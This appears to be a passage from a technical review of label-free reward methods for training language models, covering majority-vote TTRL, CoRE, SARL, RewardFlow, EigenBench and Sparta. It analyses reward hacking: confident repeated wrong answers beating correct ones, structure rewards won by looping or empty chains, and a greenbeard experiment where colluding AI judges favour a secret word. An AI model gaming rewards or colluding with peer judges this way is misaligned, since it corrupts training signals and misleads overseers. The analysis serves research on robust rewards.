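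A model can game a majority-vote reward without intending to. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, rollouts ending in 0 earned rewards whenever enough other rollouts also ended in 0, so training made them more frequent.

### Repairs within the vote

A plain majority vote treats a narrow win the same as a wide one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes it for reducing dozens of answers to a single label and discarding the rest of the distribution. GRPO makes the problem worse. Yan and colleagues show that if a fraction f of the answers match the label, each matching answer gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). This is +3 when 10% match and only +0.33 when 90% do, so the least reliable labels have the strongest effect on each matching answer.

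Xu and colleagues measured the effect of agreement among the model's answers while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC problems. Accuracy was lowest, and updates most often reinforced wrong answers, when fewer than a quarter of the answers agreed. When more than three quarters agreed, the majority-vote labels were mostly right, but the model had little left to learn from them.

#### Labeling only clear winners

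Yan and colleagues' method, selective-complementary reinforcement learning (SCRL), gives a positive label only if the leading answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalizes answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes if the model wrote them with above-average uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. The uncertainty condition is meant to protect rare correct answers.

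An answer that matches the majority vote earns a reward equal to its share of the votes, so an answer with 40% support earns 0.4 instead of 1. Without the penalties, GRPO's normalization would cancel this scaling, so it matters only relative to them. They include a small penalty for uncertainty in general.

With 32 votes per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% accuracy on five benchmarks with SCRL, compared with 41.6% with TTRL. Most of the gain came from Minerva, where TTRL peaked at 14.5% before declining and SCRL reached 41.6%, so SCRL seems to help most where plain voting collapses. On the other four benchmarks the average gain was 2.8 points, mainly from a 10-point gain on AIME 2025. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL scored 29.5% on Minerva, below TTRL's 31.6%.

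SCRL protects less well against a popular wrong answer. In the example where the model gives the wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30%, the wrong answer passes both thresholds in about 37% of 64-answer votes, compared with winning 81% under plain voting. But the right answer passes in only about 1%, compared with winning 15% under plain voting. SCRL therefore gives far fewer labels on this question, and nearly all of them are wrong. Once the wrong answer's share has grown to 47% and the right answer's has fallen to 26%, the wrong answer passes about three-quarters of the time.

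#### Hints before the vote

Hi-TTRL changes how the model samples its answers. It first samples half of the planned group and measures how many of those answers match the most common one. If the share is between 25% and 75%, training goes ahead with those answers. Otherwise, the model writes the other half from hints, which are openings of a solution it generated itself.

When agreement is low, all the new answers continue from one long opening of up to 512 tokens. The sampler favors likely openings by raising their probabilities to the fourth power before normalizing them. When agreement is high, it uses four shorter openings and an exponent of 0.25, which gives unlikely openings a better chance of being chosen. The vote then includes both the earlier half of the answers and the new half.

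With the method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 52.2% accuracy on five math benchmarks, compared with 42.3% with TTRL, when the model chose its most likely token at each step. Two Qwen3 models gained about 3 points. On Minerva, the vote reward stayed below its maximum while the true reward kept improving. Simpler ways of making the answers more or less varied, such as changing the sampling temperature, helped Qwen3-1.7B-Base on AMC but left it well below plain TTRL on Minerva.

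The hint for low agreement is an odd remedy from the point of view of link spam, because answers that continue from the same opening are less independent and their agreement is weaker evidence. It still worked in Xu and colleagues' analysis of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on Minerva, where the hints changed many of the labels and made more of the answers correct. The likely openings there seem to have been better than average. If the most likely opening contained a mistake, the hint would spread it to more answers.

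In the 40% and 30% example, Hi-TTRL would usually do nothing, because 40% is within its target range. If the wrong answer later passed 75%, the hints would bring in more varied answers. Xu and colleagues found that such hints rarely change the label. This helps when the label is right, because the update again has wrong answers to make less likely. If the label is wrong, the hints would renew the push toward the wrong answer just as unanimity was about to stop it.

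The results for both methods come from benchmarks of about 500 questions or fewer, so it is unclear whether either would prevent collapse on the 17,000 problems that He and colleagues used. Both also rely entirely on the model's own probabilities and votes, which in the example favor the wrong answer. Correcting that answer requires outside information. For example, the tool-based checks in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can overturn a popular wrong answer.

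## Rewards from a similarity graph of answers or reasoning steps

A majority vote uses only the final result of each answer. When wrong answers outnumber right ones, the vote can't use the fact that the right ones share a clear derivation, or that the model wrote them with more confidence. A similarity graph can use both, so a smaller group of answers can sometimes beat a larger one. The graph also gives the policy more ways to influence its reward, because the policy controls the wording of its answers as well as their results.

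### How CoRE scores an answer

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, keep the training loop of TTRL but replace its majority vote with a graph of the same 64 rollouts. CoRE, short for Consensus Rewards via Equilibrium, scores the rollouts in four steps:

1. It joins two answers with an edge only if their final results match. The edge's weight, called the affinity, is A_ij = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 + s_ij)/2, where s_ij measures how similar the two texts are.
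2. It adjusts each edge for confidence, so that M_ij = A_ij × √(w_i w_j). The weight w_i is e^((ℓ_i − ℓ_max)/τ), with τ = 0.25. Here ℓ_i is the mean token log-probability of answer i, meaning the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token, and ℓ_max is the highest such average among the 64 answers.
3. It gives every answer an equal share of a total of 1, then updates the shares repeatedly. An answer's support, (Mx)_i, is the sum of its edges, each multiplied by the share of the answer at the other end. Its new share is its old share times its support, divided by the average support: x_i ← x_i (Mx)_i / Σ_j x_j (Mx)_j.
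4. When the shares settle at x*, it gives answer i the reward R_i = (Ax*)_i / max_j (Ax*)_j.

The similarity measure in step 1 compares four-character strings and gives less weight to strings that most answers contain. Two answers are similar if they use the same words and symbols, regardless of what the answers mean. Because s_ij lies between 0 and 1, the affinity of two matching answers lies between 0.55 and 1.

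The update in step 3, called replicator dynamics, comes from evolutionary game theory, where types that do better than average become more common. In CoRE, the shares gather on one cluster of answers that support each other strongly. Answers with a different final result have no edges to that cluster, so their reward is 0. Within the cluster, an answer gets a higher reward the closer its wording is to that of the others.

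CoRE also multiplies the update for each question by a number between 0 and 1, called the gate, which is roughly the average affinity within the winning cluster. Questions with higher affinity in that cluster therefore affect the policy more. If affinity ignored wording and all answers had the same confidence, CoRE would pick the same answer as a majority vote.

### When a smaller cluster wins

At the start all shares are equal, so an answer's support depends only on its edges. In a cluster of 24 matching answers, each has 23 edges. In a cluster of 8, each has 7. If all edges are equally strong, the larger cluster has more support and gains share, which gives it still more support. The smaller cluster's share falls from 25% to about 9% after one round and below 1% after two. (CoRE adds a constant that slows this down but doesn't change the winner.)

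Now suppose n* correct answers with affinity c* to each other face m wrong ones with affinity c_w, where c no longer stands for the damping factor. Each correct answer starts with support proportional to c*(n* − 1) and each wrong one with support proportional to c_w(m − 1). Mehrish and Vascon prove that the cluster with more initial support wins, so the correct one wins if

c* > c_w (m − 1)/(n* − 1)

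For 8 correct answers to beat 24 wrong ones, their affinity has to be more than 23/7 (about 3.3) times as high. Wording alone can't produce that difference, because affinities between 0.55 and 1 allow a ratio of at most 1.8. With that ratio, 8 correct answers could beat 13 wrong ones but not 14.

Higher confidence in the correct answers lowers the required ratio. If their mean token log-probability exceeds that of the wrong answers by δ, the ratio is multiplied by e^(−δ/τ). At τ = 0.25, a δ of 0.3 reduces the ratio from 3.3 to about 1, so the 8 correct answers win even if their wording is no more uniform than that of the 24 wrong ones.

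This could help with the popular wrong answers that defeat a majority vote. In the majority-vote example, where the split is 40% wrong to 30% right, 64 rollouts contain about 26 wrong answers and 19 right ones. The required ratio is then only 1.4, and a confidence lead of just over 0.08 is enough.

In one of the paper's examples, a geometry question whose correct answer is 75°, CoRE chose 75° even though 14 of 64 rollouts gave 35° and only eight gave 75°. Mehrish and Vascon credit the graph for this choice because the correct answers led in confidence by only 0.05. By their formula, though, that small lead lowers the required affinity ratio from an unattainable 1.86 to 1.52. This fits their finding that neither the graph alone nor confidence alone chose the right answer.

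On 128 fairly hard math problems, CoRE corrected the majority vote on 10 and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 4. On most of the 10, the majority vote had picked a cluster of empty or endlessly repetitive outputs. Weighting the votes by confidence was enough to reject those clusters.

### CoRE and majority vote in 42 settings

Mehrish and Vascon trained seven models on six sets of questions, with three runs for each of the 42 combinations. On average across these combinations, CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points, majority vote by 20.4, confidence-weighted voting without the graph by about 20.5, and the graph without confidence by about 19.5. Adding information about wording to the vote, without confidence, therefore made it slightly worse.

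The gains of about 20 points probably overstate how much the models learned. Llama-3.1-8B starts at 48.6% on MATH-500 but below 6% on each of the two hardest levels, which make up about half the benchmark. These scores are consistent only if the model solves nearly all the easier problems. The starting scores may come from different prompts, since the paper notes that some models score near zero without an instruction on how to mark the final answer. Errors in the starting scores wouldn't affect the 1.3-point difference between CoRE and the vote.

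CoRE scored higher than majority vote in 27 settings, tied in 2 and scored lower in 13:

| Model | Where CoRE scored lower than majority vote (points) | Average difference over six sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GPQA −4.0, AIME −1.1, MATH level 5 −0.1 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 −0.3 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH-500 −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 −0.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA −4.6, AIME −3.9, MATH-500 −1.7 | −0.4 |
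| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | MATH-500 −2.3, AIME −2.2, AMC −0.4 | +0.4 |

Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Even so, CoRE lost on MATH-500 with six of the seven models, but it won with all seven when they trained only on that benchmark's level 4 problems. The vote is probably already right on most of the easier problems, which leaves CoRE little to correct.

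Mehrish and Vascon attribute the exceptions mainly to models that are either too weak to produce a coherent correct cluster or so strong that their answers hardly differ. The second explanation doesn't fit Qwen3-8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where its accuracy was only 42.0% with majority vote and 37.4% with CoRE. The majority-vote results there had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so CoRE's lower accuracy may be noise.

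In the three settings where the paper compares training curves, CoRE also reached the vote's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps.

### The same formula with a wrong minority

The threshold formula doesn't depend on which cluster is correct, so a wrong minority can also beat a correct majority. The following example is calculated from CoRE's formulas, not taken from an experiment.

Suppose 8 wrong answers have identical wording and an affinity of 1, while 24 correct answers vary in wording and have an affinity of 0.75. Before adjusting for confidence, the initial support is proportional to 7 × 1 = 7 for each wrong answer and 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 for each correct one. The wrong cluster ends up with more support if its confidence weight is over 17.25/7, or 2.46, times as large. At τ = 0.25, that requires a mean token log-probability about 0.23 higher (0.25 × ln 2.46), such as a typical token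 probability of 0.88 instead of 0.70.

Even fewer wrong answers can win if the model is more confident in them:

| Identically worded wrong answers, against 24 correct ones | Lead needed in mean token log-probability | Same lead as a ratio of typical token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.04 |

The calculation assumes that all answers in a cluster have the same confidence. Leads of this size occur. On the 10 questions that CoRE corrected, the cluster with the right answer led by 0.78 on average, and in one case two of the 64 answers beat a cluster of five.

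If the 8 wrong answers win, each gets a reward of 1 and the 24 correct answers get 0. The gate makes this worse because it measures uniformity. Its value would be 0.875 for the wrong cluster, but only 0.72 if the correct cluster had won.

The policy controls both wording and confidence, and repeated wording tends to come with high confidence. If a model writes the same 300-token text a quarter of the time, the probabilities of those tokens multiply to 1/4. Their average logarithm is ln(1/4)/300, or −0.005, which is almost the maximum of 0. Eight copies of such a text would beat the 24 varied answers if the typical token probability in those answers is below about 0.79.

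Training could widen the gap. Each update makes the rewarded texts more probable, which raises the mean token log-probability that CoRE uses as confidence in the next round. Majority vote doesn't use confidence, so a winning answer benefits only by getting more votes.

CoRE also keeps shaping the wording of answers after they all agree. Under majority vote, a question with unanimous answers has no further effect on training. CoRE still gives those answers slightly different rewards depending on their wording, and GRPO's normalization enlarges the differences. The update therefore favors the most typical text, which has the kind of regularity that link spammers try to hide.

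Mehrish and Vascon don't report any of this happening. They also don't test CoRE under prolonged training or deliberate exploitation, and there appear to be no outside tests. Their largest training set, MATH-500, has 500 problems, just under the 512 at which He and colleagues saw majority-vote training collapse. Most of CoRE's results therefore come from training sets too small to show whether it prevents collapse.

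The closest evidence on confidence comes from experiments that rewarded it directly. He et al. trained a model with the mean token log-probability, the same quantity that CoRE uses, as its only reward. The model learned to fill its answers with repetitive text, because predictable tokens raise the average. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that several confidence rewards gave a useful signal early in training on programming problems. By step 100, though, answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 and had become at least 17 times as repetitive.

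CoRE puts less pressure on confidence than these rewards do. It uses confidence to select and weight the winning cluster, then rewards each answer for its similarity to that cluster. A highly confident answer with an unusual result gets no reward unless at least one other answer shares that result. How much this protects the policy over a long run is unknown.

### Distance from the group's center

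Other methods compare the model's internal activity instead of its wording. *Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Latent-GRPO, which uses the hidden state at the last token of each answer, the list of numbers the model computes just before it stops writing. The method estimates a center for the group's hidden states, giving less weight to outliers, and rewards answers whose hidden states are close to that center.

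With Qwen3-4B, scoring answers by eigenvector centrality gave 80.6% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 82.3% for scoring by distance from the center. Scoring by distance was also about two points better with two smaller models. These comparisons measured accuracy and speed but not resistance to gaming.

The method relies on correct answers clustering tightly and wrong ones scattering. Zhang and colleagues support this with 1,000 rollouts, in which wrong answers were about four times as far from the center as correct ones. But 913 of the rollouts were correct, so the center was bound to lie among the correct answers. The result doesn't show where the center would be if most answers shared the same mistake.

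Latent-GRPO also rescales the rewards in every group so that the closest answer gets 1 and the farthest gets 0. Even when all the answers are nearly alike, some still get the full reward and others none, so training continues, as it does with CoRE. The hidden states change as the policy trains, so an update can move answers closer together without improving them.

### Rewards for the shape of one reasoning trace

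A reward can also depend on the graph of reasoning steps within a single answer, without comparing that answer with others. The policy then creates the whole graph, just as a site owner chooses all of a site's internal links.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, split the model's written reasoning into steps and use a second model to represent the meaning of each step as a list of numbers. An algorithm then groups similar steps into types, which might correspond to calculating or checking. Each type is a node, and an edge joins two types if a step of one directly follows a step of the other. The reward is

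C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

The clustering coefficient C measures how often two neighbors of a node are also connected to each other. L is the average number of edges on the shortest path between two nodes. The design follows earlier studies in which reasoning graphs with high clustering and short paths tended to occur with accurate answers.

A trace that goes from step type A to B to C and back to A earns the maximum reward of 1, because all three nodes are joined to each other, so C = 1 and L = 1. A trace that goes through ten types without repeating any has C = 0 and L = 3.67, for a reward of 0.21. The reward thus favors returning to earlier types of step, whether or not the return accomplishes anything.

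Longer traces don't prevent this. On math problems, SARL sets the number of types to about the square root of the number of steps. A trace of 100 steps therefore has about ten types, which can form 45 pairs. Its 99 transitions are more than enough to connect every pair.

#### What SARL's results show

With GRPO, SARL raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four math benchmarks from 64.5% to 72.2%. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 71.7%, and using majority vote raised it to 71.1%. SARL raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 18.7% to only 20.7%, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 23.3%.

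The results for Qwen3-4B may be similar because every reward that Wang and colleagues tried made its answers shorter, and part of the gain may come from finishing more answers within a length limit. Before training, its answers on AIME 2025 averaged 7,728 tokens, close to the 8,192-token limit used in training. Its accuracy was 31.7%, while Zhang and colleagues list 65.6% for the untrained Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark. A length limit probably explains much of the difference.

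On WildBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests, SARL improved Qwen3-4B's score by 4.4 to 10.4 points when combined with PPO, depending on which AI model did the judging.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could exploit the structure reward, and they tested how well it holds up under selection. They sampled 256 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, chose the answer with the highest structure reward from pools of different sizes, and checked whether it was correct. For the trained model, the results were:

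| Answers in the pool | Structure reward of the chosen answer | Chosen answer correct | Pool contains a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| 8 | 0.575 | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| 32 | 0.713 | 59.4% | 69.7% |
| 256 | 0.817 | 60.0% | 80.0% |

After training, selecting answers by reward works well in small pools, but as pools grow beyond 32 answers, the reward keeps rising while accuracy stays at about 60%. Before training, half of the problems had a correct answer in a pool of 256, and selecting by reward picked a correct answer for all of those. The reward may have become a weaker guide once the policy had trained on it, but the additional problems that the trained model could solve may also be harder to judge.

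In this test, accuracy didn't collapse. But the test only selects among answers the policy already writes, and longer training could teach it to write different ones. Wang and colleagues also found that only 0.14% of the trained model's answers connected every type of step to every other, so the policy hadn't converged on the simplest way to earn the maximum reward. But the share of steps that returned to an earlier type rose from 20% to 44%.

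#### Letting the model declare its own graph

In SARL, software infers the graph from the text. Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, instead train a model to write the graph out. The model gives each step a number, a label such as "known" or "refine", and a list of the earlier steps it depends on. A program then checks

- whether the labels follow the rules, for instance that a "refine" step has exactly one parent
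- how many disconnected pieces the graph has
- what share of the text lies on routes from the starting facts to the answer
- whether any such route exists
- what share of the steps leads to the answer

The program doesn't check whether a step uses the steps it lists. If a chain starts with a "known" step and continues with "refine" steps, each listing the previous step as its parent, then by the formulas it gets full marks on all five checks, whatever the steps contain. SARL gives a low reward to a chain of different types of step. The two methods build different kinds of graph and favor quite different shapes.

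Liu and colleagues were aware of the risk and combined these checks with a reward for correct final answers, which requires an answer key. Their method, stratified clipping, prevents a good graph from making up for a wrong answer. A correct answer's advantage is 1 minus the group's accuracy, plus a bonus if its graph is better than the average for correct answers. A wrong answer's advantage is the negative of the group's accuracy, minus a penalty if its graph is worse than the average for wrong answers. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of at least +0.75 and each wrong one has at most −0.25.

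They measured what happens without this protection, using Qwen3-8B-Base after it had learned the graph format:

| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning yet | 40.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 43.8% |
| Graph rewards with stratified clipping | 46.7% |
| Graph rewards without stratified clipping | 32.5% |

Without clipping, the model ended up less accurate than before reinforcement learning. We would expect this if the policy had learned to write neat graphs instead of correct answers, although Liu and colleagues don't show examples of such outputs. On two easier benchmarks, the model trained without clipping did better than the starting model but worse than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

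Clipping wasn't enough either. When Liu and colleagues removed the two checks on whether the steps lead to the answer, accuracy fell to 35.8%. The remaining checks reward tidy labels, few separate pieces and short detours, which seem to be poor targets on their own for hard problems.

### A graph of observed events

*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents to take a series of actions in environments such as simulated homes, an online shop and a box-pushing puzzle. It builds a graph in which each node is a state of the environment and each edge means that an action changed one state into another, so the policy can't add an edge just by declaring it. When several attempts at a task reach the same state, RewardFlow merges their paths there.

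A state's score depends on the shortest recorded path from it to success. If that path has d actions, the score is γ^d, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A state with no recorded path scores 0. An action's reward is the score of the state after it minus the score of the state before it.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent in the shop finds the right product but picks the wrong option and fails. In another attempt, the agent reaches the same product page and completes the purchase two actions later, so the page scores 0.81. If the page before it is three actions from success, that page scores 0.73, and the action that led to the product page receives a reward of +0.08 even though the first attempt failed.

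This design blocks the main tricks of a link farm. Adding states doesn't raise a score, because only the shortest path to success counts. Looping gains nothing, because the rewards along a loop add up to zero before normalization. If no attempt succeeds, every state scores zero.

On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, Qwen2.5-3B completed 75.5% of tasks after training with RewardFlow, compared with 49.2% after training with GRPO. RewardFlow combines the graph rewards with an ordinary reward for completing the task. The success rate was 59.4% with the task reward alone and 7.0% with the graph rewards alone, which is below the untrained model's 13.5%. Although the graph was built from real events, its rewards helped only when combined with the task reward.

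Feng and colleagues also tried spreading the scores with personalized PageRank, a version of PageRank whose random jumps go to chosen nodes. It did worse than the shortest-path rule, with success rates of 52.3% versus 62.8% on ALFWorld and 35.2% versus 49.5% on the puzzle. These tests measured learning and did not examine resistance to manipulation.

When the agent searches for information, the retrieved passages vary with the query, so RewardFlow merges states with similar text instead of requiring an exact match. The policy writes the queries, so it can influence which states look alike. A failed search might earn credit because its results resemble those of a successful one. Accuracy stayed between 43.8% and 45.0% when Feng and colleagues varied the similarity required for a match, but they didn't test a policy that had learned to produce false matches.

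## Rewards and rankings from models that judge each other

Majority votes and similarity graphs need answers that a program can compare. A reply to a request for advice has no final result to extract, and two good replies may share little wording. Developers can instead ask other language models which reply is better. Each judgment works like a link from the judge to the model whose reply it prefers.

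### How EigenBench turns judgments into scores

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, use such judgments to measure how well models fit a description of values such as kindness or conservatism, which they call a constitution. Every model is both a candidate and a judge, and there is no answer key. The method has six steps:

1. Two models reply to the same prompt, usually a question from the forum r/AskReddit. They don't see the constitution or know that anyone will judge them.
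2. Another model reads the constitution, comments on each reply separately, and then picks the better one or declares a tie. It doesn't know who wrote them.
3. The judge compares the replies again in the opposite order. If its choice flips with the order, the comparison counts as a tie.
4. A statistical model assigns a strength s_ij to every judge i and candidate j. The ratio s_ij/s_ik gives the odds that judge i prefers j's reply to k's, leaving ties aside.
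5. The strengths and the judges' tendency to declare ties determine a trust matrix T. The entry T_ij is the estimated probability that judge i would pick j's reply as the best of all, so each row adds up to 1.
6. The scores t solve t = tT, which means that t_j is the sum of t_i × T_ij over all judges i.

The last step uses EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for rating members of peer-to-peer networks. It starts with equal scores and multiplies them by T until they stop changing. A model's final score is the average trust it receives from the judges, weighted by the judges' own scores.

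Chang and colleagues also describe t as the result of a process in which models take turns as judge. Each judge passes the role to the model whose reply it rates best, and a model's score is the share of time it spends as judge in the long run. This is the random surfer model without the jumps to random pages.

In a made-up example with three models, model C has a high opinion of itself that the others don't share:

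| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Judge B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Judge C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Plain average | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 |
| EigenTrust score | 0.378 | 0.422 | 0.200 |

C's score falls from 0.267 to 0.200 because EigenTrust gives C's judgments a weight of 0.2 instead of one third. For publication, Chang and colleagues convert the scores to a chess-style rating, 1500 + 400 log10(N t_j), where N is the number of models. On this scale, A, B and C would get about 1522, 1541 and 1411.

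### Whether better models judge better

The weighting makes sense only if models that fit the constitution better are also better at judging whether others fit it. Chang and colleagues call this the key insight of the method in their conference slides. They are less certain in a footnote to the paper, where they suggest that kind models are probably better judges of kindness, but plainspoken models may not be better judges of plainspokenness.

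A test of the method used GPQA's 448 science questions, which have known answers. Each judge saw the answers two models had chosen and picked one, without being given a constitution or the correct answer. Its choice therefore depended mainly on which answer it believed, and T measured how much the models agreed about science.

EigenBench's peer ranking of 15 models came close to their ranking by accuracy. It put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order and 12 in the wrong order. Kendall's tau, the difference between these two counts divided by the total, is about 0.77. A random ranking would agree this closely with the accuracy ranking about once in 200,000 tries. Kimi K2 accounted for five of the 12 errors because it was third by accuracy but eighth in the peer ranking.

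This is good evidence for peer judgment on factual questions but weak evidence for weighting judges by trust. The trust scores ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076, so the most trusted judge counted about 1.6 times as much as the least trusted. A plain average would probably have given a similar ranking. GPQA also suits the premise unusually well, since a model that knows an answer can both give it and recognize it.

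Kindness has no answer key, so Chang and colleagues asked seven people, including some of the authors, to compare the models' replies. They turned each person's choices into a list of trust scores and measured the distances between lists. The average distance was 0.366 between two different people and 0.313 between a person and a model, so people differed more from each other than from the models. The average between people also falls to 0.313 if it includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Some of the difference between people may be noise, as each person made only about 400 judgments. The models' judgments of kindness seem to lie within the range of human opinion, but this doesn't show that the kinder models judged it better.

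### Facts and taste

EigenTrust uses one number for two abilities, replying well and judging well. *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) measures them separately. Twelve models write templates with blanks, along with sets of words to fill them, so that each set turns the template into a true description of a different subject. One template, about finding a route by following local signals, fits bacteria, mountain climbers and foraging ants. The models then grade each other's work from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factual accuracy and beauty.

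To rate the judges' factual competence, Nordfors first subtracts each judge's average grade from that judge's grades, which removes differences in leniency. The method then finds a number u for each judge and a number v for each text so that the products u × v best approximate the remaining grades, up to a common factor. Here v measures the text's accuracy, and u measures how closely the judge's grades follow the shared pattern. This u is also the judge's eigenvector centrality in a graph of agreement between judges, so a judge rates highly by agreeing with other highly rated judges.

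Nordfors accepts giving judges extra weight for agreement only on factual questions. When competent judges agree about a factual claim, it is probably because the claim is true or false and they can tell. When they agree about beauty, they may only share a convention, and extra weight for agreement would reward conformity. For criteria like beauty, Nordfors therefore weights judges by consistency. The judges grade everything relative to a reference text whose grade is fixed at 5, 6, 7 or 8, and a judge gets more weight if its grades keep the same pattern when that number changes, though a judge can also be consistently wrong.

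By this argument, EigenBench's success on GPQA doesn't carry over to kindness. Models may agree about science because they know some science, but agree about kindness because their developers rewarded similar manners. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference when they combined models' rankings of each other's answers. The combined rankings matched human preferences best on tasks with clear right answers, such as mathematics, and less reliably on creative writing.

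In the Metanym Game, the models that wrote the best texts were only middling judges, which counts against EigenBench's premise. A model's total rating, which combines writing and judging, had a correlation of 0.98 with its score on GPQA Diamond. That is impressive for a test without an answer key, but the twelve models differ so much in size that they would probably rank similarly on many tests.

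The five models with the highest totals form a council that issues the official grades. In an example from Nordfors, four of the five council members are versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, although the twelve players came from three companies. The Claude models may be the best at spotting errors, or they may have gained centrality by agreeing with each other. The agreement graph alone can't show which explanation is right.

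### The greenbeard experiment

EigenBench hides the models' names, but this helps only if judges can't recognize a reply some other way. Chang and colleagues tested this weakness with a secret word. They named the experiment after the greenbeard effect in biology, in which carriers of a gene show a visible sign and favor others who show it.

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 Mini different instructions to create three honest personas: one neutral, one corporate and one Taoist. They then added one to five identical greenbeard personas, which were told to use the word "plebeian" in their replies and to prefer replies containing it.

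The greenbeards' average score rose quickly as their number grew. The honest personas' scores barely moved relative to each other, even when the greenbeards outnumbered them five to three. This makes sense because the secret word gave a greenbeard no reason to favor one honest persona over another. But Chang and colleagues rescaled the three honest scores to a fixed average, so their graph doesn't show how much trust the honest personas lost as a group.

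The greenbeards also didn't always follow the instruction to prefer their own replies. Chang and colleagues expect that with a more forceful prompt, the greenbeards would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

The equation t = tT suggests that they might not need a majority. Suppose two greenbeards join three honest personas. The honest judges rate all five equally, the greenbeards treat the three honest personas alike, and nobody declares a tie. The greenbeards' combined share of the score is then:

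| How often a greenbeard prefers a greenbeard's reply to an honest one | Share if all judges count equally | Share under EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 53% | 59% |
| 95% | 61% | 85% |
| 99% | 63% | 96% |

These figures are calculations, not experimental results. They show that weighting judges by their scores can make this attack much stronger, even though it reduced the effect of C's high rating of itself in the three-model example. The other judges in that example rated C poorly, but the honest judges here don't mark the greenbeards down. Trust that reaches a greenbeard mostly stays within the group, much as a surfer who never jumps can't leave a site that has no outgoing links. EigenBench also has a version with jumps to human judgments, which would let some of the trust leave the group.

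This experiment comes closer to a link farm than any other AI experiment so far. But under ordinary PageRank, a link farm gets some score from random jumps even if no outside page links to it, whereas greenbeards need some trust from honest judges. That shouldn't be hard to get, because their replies can be perfectly good apart from one odd word.

### Peer judgment as a training reward

EigenBench is a benchmark, so it measures models without changing them. Chang and colleagues used it to evaluate a version of Llama 3.1 8B that another group had fine-tuned, without using EigenBench scores, to follow a constitution about being loving. In a comparison of six models, the fine-tuned version scored 1573 and the original scored 1426.

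No published work appears to use an EigenTrust score as a training reward, but several projects train models on peer judgments. *Sparta Alignment* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to EigenBench. It starts with ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on different data. For each prompt, two models reply and the other eight grade both replies. Grades from judges with a higher reputation count more toward each reply's average. The winner's reputation then rises and the loser's falls, so models that win gain more influence as judges.

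After every 1,000 prompts, all ten models train on the results with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the winning reply more probable relative to the losing one. Jiang and colleagues ran eight rounds, then picked the model that did best on a labeled validation set.

The method beat four alternatives and the best starting model in 10 of 12 test settings. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.3% on GSM8K and from 19.9% to 21.2% on the hardest MATH problems. The gain was larger on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, where the score rose from 5.36 to 7.12 out of 10. Another language model graded those answers, so part of that gain could come from the grader and the judges scoring the same kinds of answers highly.

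It is unclear how much the reputations helped the judging. Without reputation updates, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 76.5%, below the starting point. But reputation also influences which models face each other, so this result doesn't isolate its effect on the grades. A model's reputation correlated only weakly with its actual performance (0.21 on average).

The reputation formula may also have a loophole. Jiang and colleagues wanted a model to gain more by defeating a stronger opponent, but the formula as printed gives a larger gain whenever the two reputations are far apart, no matter which model wins. A model with a high reputation could therefore raise it further by beating weak opponents.

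Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, extended the method in two ways. A program now picks prompts on which the models still differ in quality, and one version uses the judges' grades directly as the reward in GRPO. They tested three pools of models on 12 benchmarks:

| Average score | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparta Alignment | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.579 |
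| New prompt selection, DPO | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.576 |
| New prompt selection, GRPO | 0.563 | 0.544 | 0.609 |

Peer grades can thus work as a direct reward, at least for a short time. The training lasted eight rounds of 64 duels, too short to show whether the models would eventually learn to exploit their judges. Hahn and colleagues warn that someone who controlled one model in the pool could inflate its reputation, skew the grading and pass bad examples to all the others. They say the reputation system offers some protection but isn't a formal defense.

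Other projects do not use reputations. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (2025) weights each panel member's grade equally and adds up the grades. In *CoMAS* (2025), agents discuss a question, score each other's contributions, and earn rewards based on those scores.

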